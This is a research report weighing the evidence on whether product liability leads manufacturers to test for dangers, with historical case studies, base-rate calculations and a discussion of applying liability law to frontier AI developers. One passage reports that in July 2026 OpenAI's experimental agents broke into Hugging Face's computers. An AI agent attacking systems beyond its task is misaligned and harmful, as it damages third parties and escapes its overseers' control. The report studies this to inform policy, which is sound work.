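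Castaing (1994), Chrysler's head of vehicle engineering, said in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice* that fear of lawsuits made engineers reluctant to criticize their own designs in writing. In his example, an engineer writes a memo proposing an antilock brake that pulses 20 times a second instead of five, and says it would be better and cheaper. If someone later sues over the old brake, the memo becomes evidence that the company knew the old brake was deficient. He also said companies sometimes delayed improvements because a jury might take a quick change as an admission of fault.

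His best evidence was a comparison with Europe. In 1992 Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability suits in the United States, while Ford of Europe faced one. Yet Volvo and Mercedes had excellent reputations for safety, which shows that carmakers can develop safer cars without facing many lawsuits at home. But European companies also sold cars in the United States and answered to regulators in both places, so the comparison doesn't show that American lawsuits made American cars worse.

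Some experimental evidence supports Castaing's worry about written records. In the article for the Cato Institute, Viscusi, an economist who studies product liability, described an experiment he ran with mock jurors. They read about a company that had weighed the cost of a safety device against the lives it would save, using the federal car safety agency's method and valuing each life at more than courts usually award for a death. The jurors still wanted to punish the company. In a real case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch that the company could have changed for 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 in retooling. Viscusi blames the award on Chrysler's analysis of the risk. An appeals court later threw out the punitive damages.

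In both cases the company had studied a danger and decided not to fix it. Liability may therefore discourage companies from writing down why they accepted a risk more than it discourages them from testing.

### What happened to accident rates

In the 1980s Priest compared the growth of product litigation with death rates and injuries treated in emergency rooms. Litigation had grown enormously since the early 1970s, but he saw no effect on accidents. He called the study exploratory. Its main weakness is that his figures included every accident in broad categories, whether or not a defective product contributed to it.

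Suppose a country has 1,000 accidents a year, and better products would have prevented 150 of them. If liability leads manufacturers to prevent a third of those 150, the total falls to 950. But if people also become richer and use 6% more of these products, the total rises to 1,007. A study of the total would then find no benefit from liability, even though it had prevented a third of the preventable accidents.

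Long-term trends can instead make liability look more effective than it was. American road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, according to the Cato Institute article. Most other accidental death rates have also been falling since long before strict liability. A study that only compared the years before and after the change in the law would credit liability with lives saved by better roads and hospitals.

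Some economists have tried to avoid both problems by comparing states. Higgins (1978) looked at fatal accidents in the home after each state's highest court abolished the privity rule. Deaths fell in states with low levels of education and rose in states with high levels. The fall would make sense if less educated buyers knew less about risks and so needed more protection, but the rise is hard to explain. Courts had also made many exceptions to the privity rule before they abolished it, so the change Higgins measured may have been small.

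Researchers later tested whether safety got worse when states limited lawsuits. Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, and found no significant difference in chemical accidents, deaths from medical errors or many other risks. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000, excluding road deaths, and estimated that state limits on lawsuits had on balance prevented 24,000 deaths, or about 1,200 a year. As Polinsky and Shavell summarize their explanation, liability raises the price of safety equipment and services, so people buy less of them.

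All these comparisons between states are seriously flawed as measures of liability's effect on product design, because manufacturers usually sell the same design in every state. If the threat of punitive damages in Texas leads a company to redesign its lawnmower, customers in Nebraska, which does not allow punitive damages, get the safer mower too. The two states would then have the same accident rate even if punitive damages had worked perfectly. The comparisons better measure liability's effect on local behavior, such as how doctors treat patients.

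### Graham's studies of cars

John Graham used two methods in a 1991 study of liability and car safety. The first was a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. He measured liability by counting each year's court opinions on crashworthiness in a legal database, and compared the count with deaths in passenger cars from 1950 to 1988. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but this could have been due to chance.

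The regression was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, partly because it had only 39 years of data. It also measured liability by published opinions, which leave out cases that settled, so a rule that frightened carmakers into settling every claim would have looked like no liability. The biggest difficulty is that crashworthiness suits and federal standards increased over the same period, so a regression on national data can't reliably separate their effects.

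Graham's case studies are more informative. He examined five safety problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, transmissions in Ford vehicles, the roll bar on the Jeep CJ, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He concluded that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. He thought liability wasn't necessary for any of the improvements, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. In some cases, though, he thought it had contributed to the change or would have been enough on its own.

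Graham's test doesn't account for how much sooner liability brings a change. If lawsuits led a company to fix a fuel tank five years before regulators would have required it, liability was unnecessary by his test, even though the earlier fix may have saved many lives. His method also depends on his judgment of what would have happened otherwise, and companies don't always reveal why they make a change.

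The Pinto recall shows how hard it is to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of other pressures. Polinsky and Shavell note that Ford modified older Pintos even though a jury might see this as an admission of guilt, and they take this as a sign that Ford acted for reasons other than lawsuits. But Ford agreed to the recall four months after the Grimshaw verdict, when federal officials and the press were also pressing it to act. Any or all of these pressures could explain Ford's decision.

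### Small planes and vaccines

Small private planes are a good test case because manufacturers' liability costs rose quickly. Robert Martin reported that the industry spent $24 million on product claims and legal defense against them in 1976, and $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig calculated that liability costs per death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to $223,600 in 1985. If liability improves safety, accidents should have fallen faster than they did before costs rose.

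Martin found that the fatal accident rate in general aviation fell much more steeply in the two decades before 1970 than in the two decades after, when strict liability applied. He and Craig both concluded that lawsuits had not made flying safer. Martin clearly sympathizes with the manufacturers, judging by his title, *General Aviation Manufacturing: An Industry Under Siege*. The slowdown could also have happened regardless of liability, since the easiest improvements tend to come first.

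A better design also takes a long time to affect the accident rate, because small planes last for decades. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. At the 1994 rate, new planes replaced less than 1% of the fleet a year, so even a perfectly safe new model would hardly have changed the overall accident rate.

Liability was probably one cause of that fall in sales. Randy Nelson and James Drews (2008) found that strict liability increased the accident rate because it depressed sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. Some pilots turned to kits instead. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) explains that a pilot who assembles a plane at home is legally its manufacturer, so for most claims over how it was built, there is nobody else to sue. Some kit designers supplied instructions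 for setting up separate companies to build, own and fly the plane. Each factory-built plane could have become safer while flying as a whole became more dangerous.

In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to compare similar planes just before and after they lost this protection. The probability of an accident fell by about 14% once the owner could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. Owners retired old planes, made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans. This is one of the best-designed studies in the field, but it measures the care that owners take, since a manufacturer can't change how it tested a plane it designed 18 years earlier.

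Richard Manning's study of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus found an even sharper rise in lawsuits against manufacturers, from an average of two a year in 1978 to 1980 to 217 a year in 1985 to 1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but manufacturers could not change it quickly because a new vaccine needed years of trials and the FDA's approval. A safer whooping cough vaccine reached American infants in the 1990s. The study is good evidence that a sharp rise in lawsuits does not produce a safer vaccine within a few years, but weak evidence about longer periods.

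### Research spending and medical implants

To see whether liability leads manufacturers to spend more on research, Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' research spending with their liability costs as a share of sales. Research budgets pay for tests as well as inventions, so this is the closest any of the statistical work comes to measuring safety testing. Higher liability costs went with more research spending at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels.

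People have read the same result in opposite ways. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) uses it to argue that the more extreme claims about liability suppressing research have no basis. Viscusi himself, in the Cato Institute article, stresses the harm at the top of the range and says that courts penalize new technology. He also admits that causation is hard to sort out. Industries with many patents have high liability costs, but this may be because new products attract suits.

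Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found clearer evidence of cause and effect in medical implants. Around 1990 many patients sued over a jaw implant that broke down in the body. When the small company that made it went bankrupt, the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont eventually won, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Patents on implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers from most such suits.

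The comparison with other devices makes this study more convincing than one that only follows a trend. But patents measure invention rather than safety, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. The study also describes an unusual situation, in which suppliers had very little to gain from a market and a great deal to lose. Leaving the market can cost such a supplier less than testing every product that uses its material.

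Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* contrasts cases like this with CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the inside of the body. Americans had more than 62 million scans in 2006, up from about three million in 1980. In late 2009 the press reported that several hospitals had exposed patients to far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce the dose, relative to makers of other devices. They attribute this to patients' and hospitals' new awareness of the risk. Publicity about an accident can thus lead manufacturers to work on safety without a court order, although they may also have expected lawsuits in this case.

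### Polinsky and Shavell against Goldberg and Zipursky

By 2010 Polinsky and Shavell thought this research was strong enough to question product liability altogether, at least for widely sold products. They also argued that buyers and regulators already push the makers of such products toward safety, so liability can add only a little, at too high a cost. On average, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

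Polinsky and Shavell give examples of buyers abandoning products they thought were dangerous. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after contaminated juice killed one person and made about 60 ill. Tylenol lost most of its market share in 1982 after seven people died from poisoned capsules, and recovered much of it after the manufacturer switched to tamper-resistant packaging. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in three years because of reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A federal study later attributed the acceleration to driver error, so buyers may have punished Audi for a defect that didn't exist. All three dangers were sudden and easy to understand, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that hidden or delayed harms are different.

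The effects of lawsuits and buyers' reactions are also hard to separate. In a study of 29 product liability suits, Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that news of a suit significantly reduced the company's share price. According to Geistfeld, the loss was larger than the liability. Polinsky and Shavell agree that litigation can alert buyers and regulators to a danger. If it does, lawsuits led to some of the safety that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the market.

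Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied in the same journal that the evidence was "surprisingly scant". One of their objections is that most of the studies measure only what happened when liability expanded in the 1970s and 1980s. Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion would apply to every ground for suing a manufacturer, including negligence and fraud as well as the strict liability that courts adopted in the 1960s. If it were followed, manufacturers of widely sold products could face less liability than they did under the old privity rule.

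This objection is strong. A manufacturer that already feared negligence suits in 1960 might not have changed much when strict liability arrived, even if those suits had been keeping its products safe. A study of the years after 1963 therefore can't show what would happen if nobody could sue at all.

Their other objections are less about evidence. They argue that hardly any body of law could meet a demand for statistical proof that it works, and that Polinsky and Shavell place too much faith in markets and regulators. They also believe that people wrongfully injured by a manufacturer should be able to hold it accountable, whatever the effect on accident rates. Someone can accept this last point and still doubt that lawsuits lead to testing.

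Polinsky and Shavell held to their position in a reply published the same year, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, since supporters of liability mostly can't show that it improves safety enough to justify its cost, and critics can't show that abolishing it would do no harm.

Others have taken positions in between. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) calls the system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism", but its goal is to improve the system, and it predicts that the effects will differ widely between industries. Hylton (2013) proposes reforms that courts could make without new legislation, including changes to the vague standards that engineers complain about.

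Polinsky and Shavell excluded surveys of executives because these do not measure accidents. That was reasonable given their question, but the surveys are some of the most relevant evidence on whether liability leads companies to test their products. A company can start testing because of liability long before anyone could detect the benefit in national statistics, and only the surveys could have shown this.

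### Liability in industries that already have regulators

Cars, planes and vaccines had federal safety regulators during most of the years these studies cover, so the studies estimate the effect of adding more liability to existing regulation. For frontier AI, the question is what effect liability would have without regulation, which could be quite different.

Suppose an industry causes 1,000 injuries a year. Liability alone would prevent 300 of them, and regulation alone would prevent 400, including 250 that liability would also prevent. Once regulation is in place, 600 injuries remain, and adding liability prevents only 50 of them. A study of the regulated industry would correctly find that liability reduced injuries by about 8%, but that figure would greatly understate its effect in an unregulated industry, where liability would prevent 30% of injuries.

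The studies could also err in the other direction, by overstating what liability would achieve without a regulator. Plaintiffs often rely on regulators' statistics and on tests that regulators prompted, as in the Pinto case, and without a regulator they might have had less evidence. We can't tell from the studies which of these effects is larger.

Polinsky and Shavell say that liability may do more good for products that are less regulated and have less attentive buyers than planes, cars and vaccines. They also make an exception for harm to strangers, such as fishermen whose waters a company pollutes with oil. The company's customers may not care about the fishermen, so the market does nothing to protect them. Much of the harm that dangerous capability evaluations look for would also fall on strangers. A customer who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers has no complaint about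 the product, and the hospital may never have bought it. The main skeptical argument about product liability therefore does not apply to these cases, although the hospital would still have to prove that the developer was legally responsible for what its customer did.

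## What base rate does this history support?

Federal safety laws for cars, drugs and household products came 50 to 86 years after American courts first let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with. Liability had not produced systematic testing in any of the three industries when Congress acted, so nobody knows how long it would have taken. The intervals, which average about 64 years, are only lower limits on that time, and they depend heavily on the starting date.

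### The intervals

| | First suits without privity | Federal law | Years between them | Years from strict liability (1963) to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1916 | 1966 | 50 | 3 |
| Drugs | 1852 | 1938 | 86 | None: the law came first |
| Household products | 1916 | 1972 | 56 | 9 |
| Total | | | 192 | 12 |

The long clock starts when courts first let people sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. For drugs, that was in 1852, in a New York case about a mislabeled poison. For cars and consumer products, it was in 1916, in the Buick decision, whose reasoning covered any product likely to endanger life if carelessly made. The short clock starts in 1963, when California adopted strict liability in tort.

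Each starting date comes from a single state, so both intervals overstate how long most Americans had been able to sue. Both end at the federal law rather than at the first compulsory test, because manufacturers start changing their products once they expect a law, as carmakers did with steering columns in 1967.

### Why 64 years is not the answer

A researcher who wants to know how long light bulbs last might have to unplug three working bulbs after 50, 56 and 86 months. She can't conclude that bulbs last 64 months on average, because none of the three had failed. Statisticians call these observations censored because they ended before the event happened. They show only that the wait is longer than the time observed.

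This base rate counts industries that liability led to test systematically without a regulator. Each industry can be observed only until a new federal law takes effect. For cars that happened in 1966, so we can't observe what lawsuits alone would have done after that.

Censored observations can still rule out high rates. If liability had a constant yearly rate *r* of producing systematic testing, the chance of seeing no success in *T* years would be *e*^(−*rT*). This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

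*r* = 3/*T*

and the chance of at least one success in ten years at that rate is 1 − *e*^(−10*r*).

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can't rule out a risk of 3% per operation. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients, a restriction that applies to counts of separate trials. *T* here is a length of time, like the patient-years in a drug study, for which *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution. The formula above comes from that distribution and also works for short periods, such as the 12 years of the short clock.

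On the long clock, *T* is 192 industry-years, so the rate is at most 1.6% a year and the chance of success within ten years is at most 14%. The average wait would be at least 64 years. (This matches the average of the three intervals only because there happen to be three industries and the rule has a 3 in it.)

On the short clock, *T* is 12, and the rate could be anywhere from zero to 25% a year. At 25%, the chance of success within ten years is 92% and the average wait is four years, so the short clock rules out almost nothing.

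The bounds are ceilings. A forecaster who wants a single estimate can start by assuming that all yearly rates are equally likely. The chance of a success in the next ten years is then 10/(*T* + 10), which is 5% on the long clock and 45% on the short one. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to low rates, cuts the 45% to 26%. With so few years of data, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption.

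### Which clock fits AI

The short clock fits frontier AI better because much of the long wait was for the law itself to develop. Courts took more than a century to get from the poison case to strict liability, and for most of that time many injured people had no practical way to make a manufacturer pay. Courts had abandoned privity long before AI developers released their first general-purpose models, so anyone who uses the 14% ceiling for AI has to explain why those decades of delay would recur.

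Part of the delay could recur with AI, though. In 1966, carmakers had been liable for defective wheels for fifty years, but a federal appeals court still held that they had no duty to design cars for collisions. Courts may have to settle a similar question about AI, such as whether a developer is responsible for an attack that a customer carries out with its model. Counting from the start of strict liability doesn't show how long that would take, which is a reason to consider starting dates between 1852 and 1963.

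| Starting date | Industry-years | Highest yearly rate | Highest chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suits without privity, 1852 or 1916 | 192 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1916 for all three industries | 128 | 2.3% | 21% |
| The exploding Coca-Cola bottle, 1944 | 50 | 6% | 45% |
| The Plymouth with the faulty steering, 1960 | 18 | 17% | 81% |
| Strict liability in tort, 1963 | 12 | 25% | 92% |

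Drugs add nothing to the last three rows because the 1938 Act was already in force. The 1944 date is reasonable because Justice Traynor already saw little practical difference between negligence and strict liability that year. With that date, the ceiling is 45%, so the history would suggest that liability alone is more likely than not to take over ten years. The 1960 date does not support that conclusion.

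### A rate that was not constant

The calculation requires a constant rate and independent cases, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. Neither condition holds here.

The rate was almost certainly lower in the early years. Drugs before 1916 supply a third of the industry-years (64 of 192). Most medicines on sale then were patent medicines, and nobody had yet run a modern randomized trial, so the absence of controlled trials in 1880 is hardly evidence that liability fails to produce them. Industry-years from the 1950s deserve more weight than those from the 1850s, but any specific weights would be a guess.

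The rule also relies on observation ending for reasons unrelated to how close the event was. In a medical study, a patient who leaves because he has moved to another city does little harm to the results, but one who leaves because he feels worse can distort them badly. The same problem arises here because Congress tends to act when the public is angry about a product, which is also when people sue.

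In all three industries, litigation was growing or about to grow around the time of an important federal law. The Larsen decision on crash protection came 18 months after the 1966 Act, Whitford's count of household product cases more than tripled between 1965 and 1967, and most of the suits over the cholesterol drug MER/29 followed its withdrawal in 1962. Congress may therefore have stepped in just as liability was becoming strong enough to matter, which would prevent us from seeing what liability alone would have done. If so, the long clock makes liability look slower than it was.

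### Three related cases from one country

Cars, drugs and household products were subject to the same courts, the same Congress and largely the same legal doctrines. When New York judges protected manufacturers in general, they slowed liability in every industry at once. Counting the 22 years from 1916 to 1938 once for each industry therefore treats much of the same evidence as three separate tests.

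Counting each calendar year only once gives 120 years, from 1852 to 1972, which raises the ceiling to 2.5% a year, or 22% over ten years. If the three cases count as one and the longest wait represents them all, the 86 years for drugs give a ceiling of 3.5% a year, or 29% over ten years. Both ceilings are still low, so the starting date matters more than how related the cases are.

The result also depends on how industries are counted. The table puts all household products, from toys to ladders, in one row. The National Commission on Product Safety named 16 kinds of product with unreasonably dangerous models. Giving each its own row would raise the short clock from 12 industry-years to 147 and lower the ceiling from 25% a year to 2%. That would turn a nearly uninformative result into a strong one without any new evidence. It would also bias the estimate against liability, because the Commission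 picked those products for being dangerous, and products that manufacturers already tested well were less likely to make the list.

### 1938 or 1962 for drugs

If the drug interval ends with the 1962 amendments, which dealt with effectiveness, instead of the 1938 law, it lengthens from 86 years to 110, and the total rises to 216 years. The ceiling drops slightly, to 1.4% a year and 13% over ten years. The short clock doesn't change, because both laws came before strict liability.

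Still, 1938 is the better choice. The government required safety tests from then on, so the next 24 years don't show what liability alone could do. Liability was also unlikely to produce trials of effectiveness, since useless pills rarely lead to lawsuits. But one could reasonably expect it to produce the simple toxicity tests that the Massengill company never ran on its elixir.

### Counting the insurers' successes

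Underwriters Laboratories came close to systematic testing of electrical goods without a federal regulator. If that counts as a success for household products, the 192 industry-years contain one event instead of none. The best estimate of the rate is then about 0.5% a year, and the 95% ceiling rises from 1.6% to 2.5% a year. The ceiling on the chance of an event within ten years rises from 14% to 22%.

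The laboratory's testing should count in an estimate of how often an industry starts testing without a federal regulator. It should not count in an estimate of liability's effect, because the fire insurers behind the laboratory were not responding to lawsuits. The case for counting the lawnmower makers' tests of shield strength is somewhat stronger, since lawsuits may have been one of several reasons for them. Counting the mower tests instead of the laboratory's gives the same figures.

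### Industries chosen because a law came first

The three industries are in the table because federal law made their testing systematic. An industry where lawsuits had done so first would probably have been left out, so the table was almost certain to show no successes for liability, whatever the true rate. This selection bias is a more serious flaw than the choice between 1938 and 1962.

We can still learn something from how long the waits were. If liability usually produced testing within a few years, Congress could have required it first only by acting very quickly, so all the waits in such a list would be short. If the rates were constant, the three long waits are compatible with a combined rate for liability and regulation of up to 3.3% a year, and liability's own rate can't be higher than that. The ceiling on the long clock is therefore about twice as high as the simple rule suggests,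 which means a chance of up to 28% that liability produces testing within ten years. On the short clock, the same correction raises the ceiling from 25% to 40% a year.

Cars, drugs and consumer products are some of the best-known cases of federal safety regulation, so they don't represent American manufacturing well. A better sample would consist of industries that had faced product liability suits, chosen without regard to what happened next, and would record when and why each began systematic testing.

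### From scandal to statute

Congress could move quickly once a scandal broke. The table measures the time from the first widely noticed alarm to the president's signature.

| Scandal | Alarm | Law signed | Interval | Earlier action in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | October 11, 1937 | June 25, 1938 | 8½ months | A bill since June 1933 |
| Thalidomide | July 15, 1962 | October 10, 1962 | 3 months | Hearings since 1959 |
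| Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* | November 30, 1965 | September 9, 1966 | 9 months | Ribicoff's hearings since March 1965 |
| Lead paint on toys | June 13, 2007 | August 14, 2008 | 14 months | Major amendments considered only after the recalls |

The starting dates involve some judgment. Ballentine reports that the American Medical Association heard of the elixir deaths from doctors in Tulsa on October 11. For thalidomide, the table uses the *Washington Post*'s front-page story about Frances Kelsey, which Capital & Main, a news site, dates to July 15. University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch* credits that story and the drug's recall with bringing about amendments that Congress had been debating for years. If we start instead from the first German report of birth defects, in November 1961, the interval is about 11 months.

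It is harder to say when Nader's book became a scandal. It was an immediate bestseller, according to *Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed' hits bookstores* (2010). But Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, describes it as a steady seller that took off only after General Motors' investigation of Nader became public. General Motors admitted to the investigation on March 9, 1966, six months before Johnson signed the law. When the chief counsel of Ribicoff's subcommittee learned that detectives had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told the senator he thought a strong safety bill had just passed. The Senate later approved the bill 76 to 0.

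The toy scandal also began gradually. The table starts with the recall of about 1.5 million wooden trains and accessories announced in CPSC's *RC2 Corp. Recalls Various Thomas & Friends Wooden Railway Toys* (2007), but MBT Magazine's *Toys Recalled for Lead* lists several smaller recalls from earlier that year, including one of about 4,500 toy drums on May 30. Starting with the Fisher-Price recall of August 2 would shorten the interval to just over a year. By the end of 2007, companies had recalled 25 million toys for lead, small magnets or dangerous chemicals, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2018). Congress again voted almost unanimously, by 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*.

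In three of the four cases, Congress was already working on the problem before the scandal, for five years in the case of the 1938 Act. In the fourth, toys, a regulator already existed and Congress only had to strengthen it. The time from scandal to law therefore mostly measures how fast Congress can finish a bill it has been neglecting, and doesn't show that regulation takes about a year. Over the whole period covered by the long clock, Congress passed three laws in 192 industry-years, or about one every 64 industry-years.

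A scandal isn't always necessary, either. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 to "growing concerns" about unsafe products. That law came more than two years after the National Commission's report, much slower than any of the four laws in the table.

Counting only the years until a law passed also understates how long safety testing took. The mower test came almost ten years after the 1972 Act, and compulsory crash tests with dummies took even longer.

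### Scandals without laws

Every scandal in the table led to a law because the search started with laws and looked backward for their causes, which leaves out scandals that led to no law. The idea that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals is popular among scholars. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" and describes it as an alternative to the theory that industries capture regulation for their own benefit. The paper hedges on one standard example, saying that Nader's work "purportedly" led to the car safety rules.

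Scandals that produced no law, or none for years, are easy to find in the 1930s. *Part II* of the FDA's own history describes an exhibit of dangerous or worthless products that the agency assembled to show Congress the flaws in the 1906 law. A reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". It included Radithor, a tonic containing radium that killed its users slowly and painfully, and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that injured several women's eyes and permanently blinded at least one. Both were legal, and the bill that would have covered them stayed in Congress for five years.

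Dinitrophenol is an even closer comparison because it was a new drug that its sellers had "recklessly placed upon the market", in the words of FDA head Walter Campbell. He said in 1937 that it had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. He also mentioned deaths from liver damage caused by cinchophen, a drug often recommended for rheumatism. The 1938 Act dealt with products like these, but it took the elixir deaths to get it through Congress.

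The elixir may have led to a law when the others did not because it killed more than 100 people within two months, many of them children, and investigators could trace every death to one product. The earlier harms were slower or more scattered. This is only a guess, because it rests on a handful of cases and all the failures involve the same stalled bill. With Radithor, Lash-Lure, dinitrophenol and cinchophen included, only four of eight scandals led to a law within about a year. A thorough search would probably find many more failures than successes.

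## How quickly could liability have led to testing of frontier AI?

Liability alone would probably have taken about five years after the first serious AI harm to make dangerous capability evaluations routine, and it might never have done so. Five years is short by historical standards, because AI developers faced from the start law that carmakers did not face for half a century, but it is long compared with how quickly the models change. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training before anyone had sued over the attack.

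### Where AI developers started

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in the United States could already sue a manufacturer for an injury without having a contract with it. Courts had decades of experience with design defects, and the crashworthiness cases had established that a manufacturer can owe a duty to people hurt in an accident that someone else caused. In 1916, New York had only just abandoned the privity rule, which required such a contract, and the rest of this law did not exist yet.

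Plaintiffs were also better equipped than in Nader's day. By 2022 many law firms specialized in product cases, worked for a share of the award and could pay experts for years before collecting anything. Plaintiffs also had defendants with enough money to be worth suing. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law review article by Ramakrishnan, reports that the leading AI companies and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that size can pay for ordinary injuries, though perhaps not for a catastrophe.

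Another advantage is that chatbots leave transcripts and agents leave logs, whereas the faulty part may be hard to find in a wrecked car like Helen Henningsen's Plymouth. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. But the developer keeps the rest of the record. Hugging Face asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of its agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed by late July.

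Because AI developers release models often, a developer that learns something from a claim can apply it to its next model within months, whereas a carmaker may have to wait years for a redesign. But courts don't move any faster for AI, so a jury that hears a case in 2029 about a model from 2026 will be judging a system that the developer has probably replaced several times. Whitford gave this kind of lag as one reason verdicts rarely changed household products.

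### What would slow a claim down

Strict product liability applies only to products, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let claims about a chatbot app's design proceed, treating the app as a product, but other courts do not have to follow that ruling. In the crashworthiness cases, a similar split between courts meant that carmakers' duties depended on where the victim sued.

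Many of the harms that worry people most would also depend on what a user does with the model. If a criminal gets a model to write a computer worm, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this defense usually works only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have published so many warnings about misuse that they would find it hard to claim they couldn't foresee it. Still, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse they could foresee, and states may split over AI in the same way.

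Causation is harder to prove for AI than it was for a collapsed wheel. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if she does, she may have to separate the developer's role from those of the thief and a company that modified the model.

Contract terms are a further obstacle for users. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts that software companies have largely avoided liability for decades because they made customers accept disclaimers and because lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming. Carmakers used similar disclaimers until the New Jersey court struck one down in 1960, 44 years after the Buick decision. But a hospital attacked by somebody else's AI agent has not accepted any terms, so a disclaimer would not protect the developer against its claim.

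Finally, Congress could override state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A lawyer deciding whether to spend several years on an AI case has to consider that Congress might try again. The 1966 car safety law, by contrast, left injured people's claims in place.

### The law in late 2026

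The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon make claims over software much easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound.

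The Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company and has to use the older national rules. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under other laws.

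A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had caused the harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement.

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability. Legislators have proposed several, and some states have acted.

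| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Law since 2025 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own |
| California SB 243 | Law since 2025 | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, 2025 | Would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for products |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Federal proposal | Would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would override some state law |
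| Michigan SB 760 | State bill, 2025 | Would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue, including for punitive damages |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | State bill, 2025 | Would make a developer liable for some wrongs by its model that no user intended or could foresee |

The AI LEAD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Several of these measures deal with chatbots and their users, an area where people have already sued. None of them requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but any that increases expected damages could make such testing worth its cost.

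Under California's AB 316, a developer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as a standard for AI, while other legal scholars have mostly argued that it is a poor fit and that courts should use something stricter. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers already, and it covers dangers that product liability would miss. Product liability usually applies only once a company has sold something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, so there was no sale. A developer that lets its model be stolen has also sold nothing, but it may well have been careless.

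He also worries that strict liability would make developers too cautious about releasing useful models, because they would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Under a negligence rule, a court can take the benefit to others into account.

Ramakrishnan suggests how judges could fill two gaps in negligence law. First, negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. He would extend the developer's duty to cover AI behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Second, proving carelessness is expensive when most of the experts work for the AI companies, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a model's obvious misbehavior, much as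 the California court did with the exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944.

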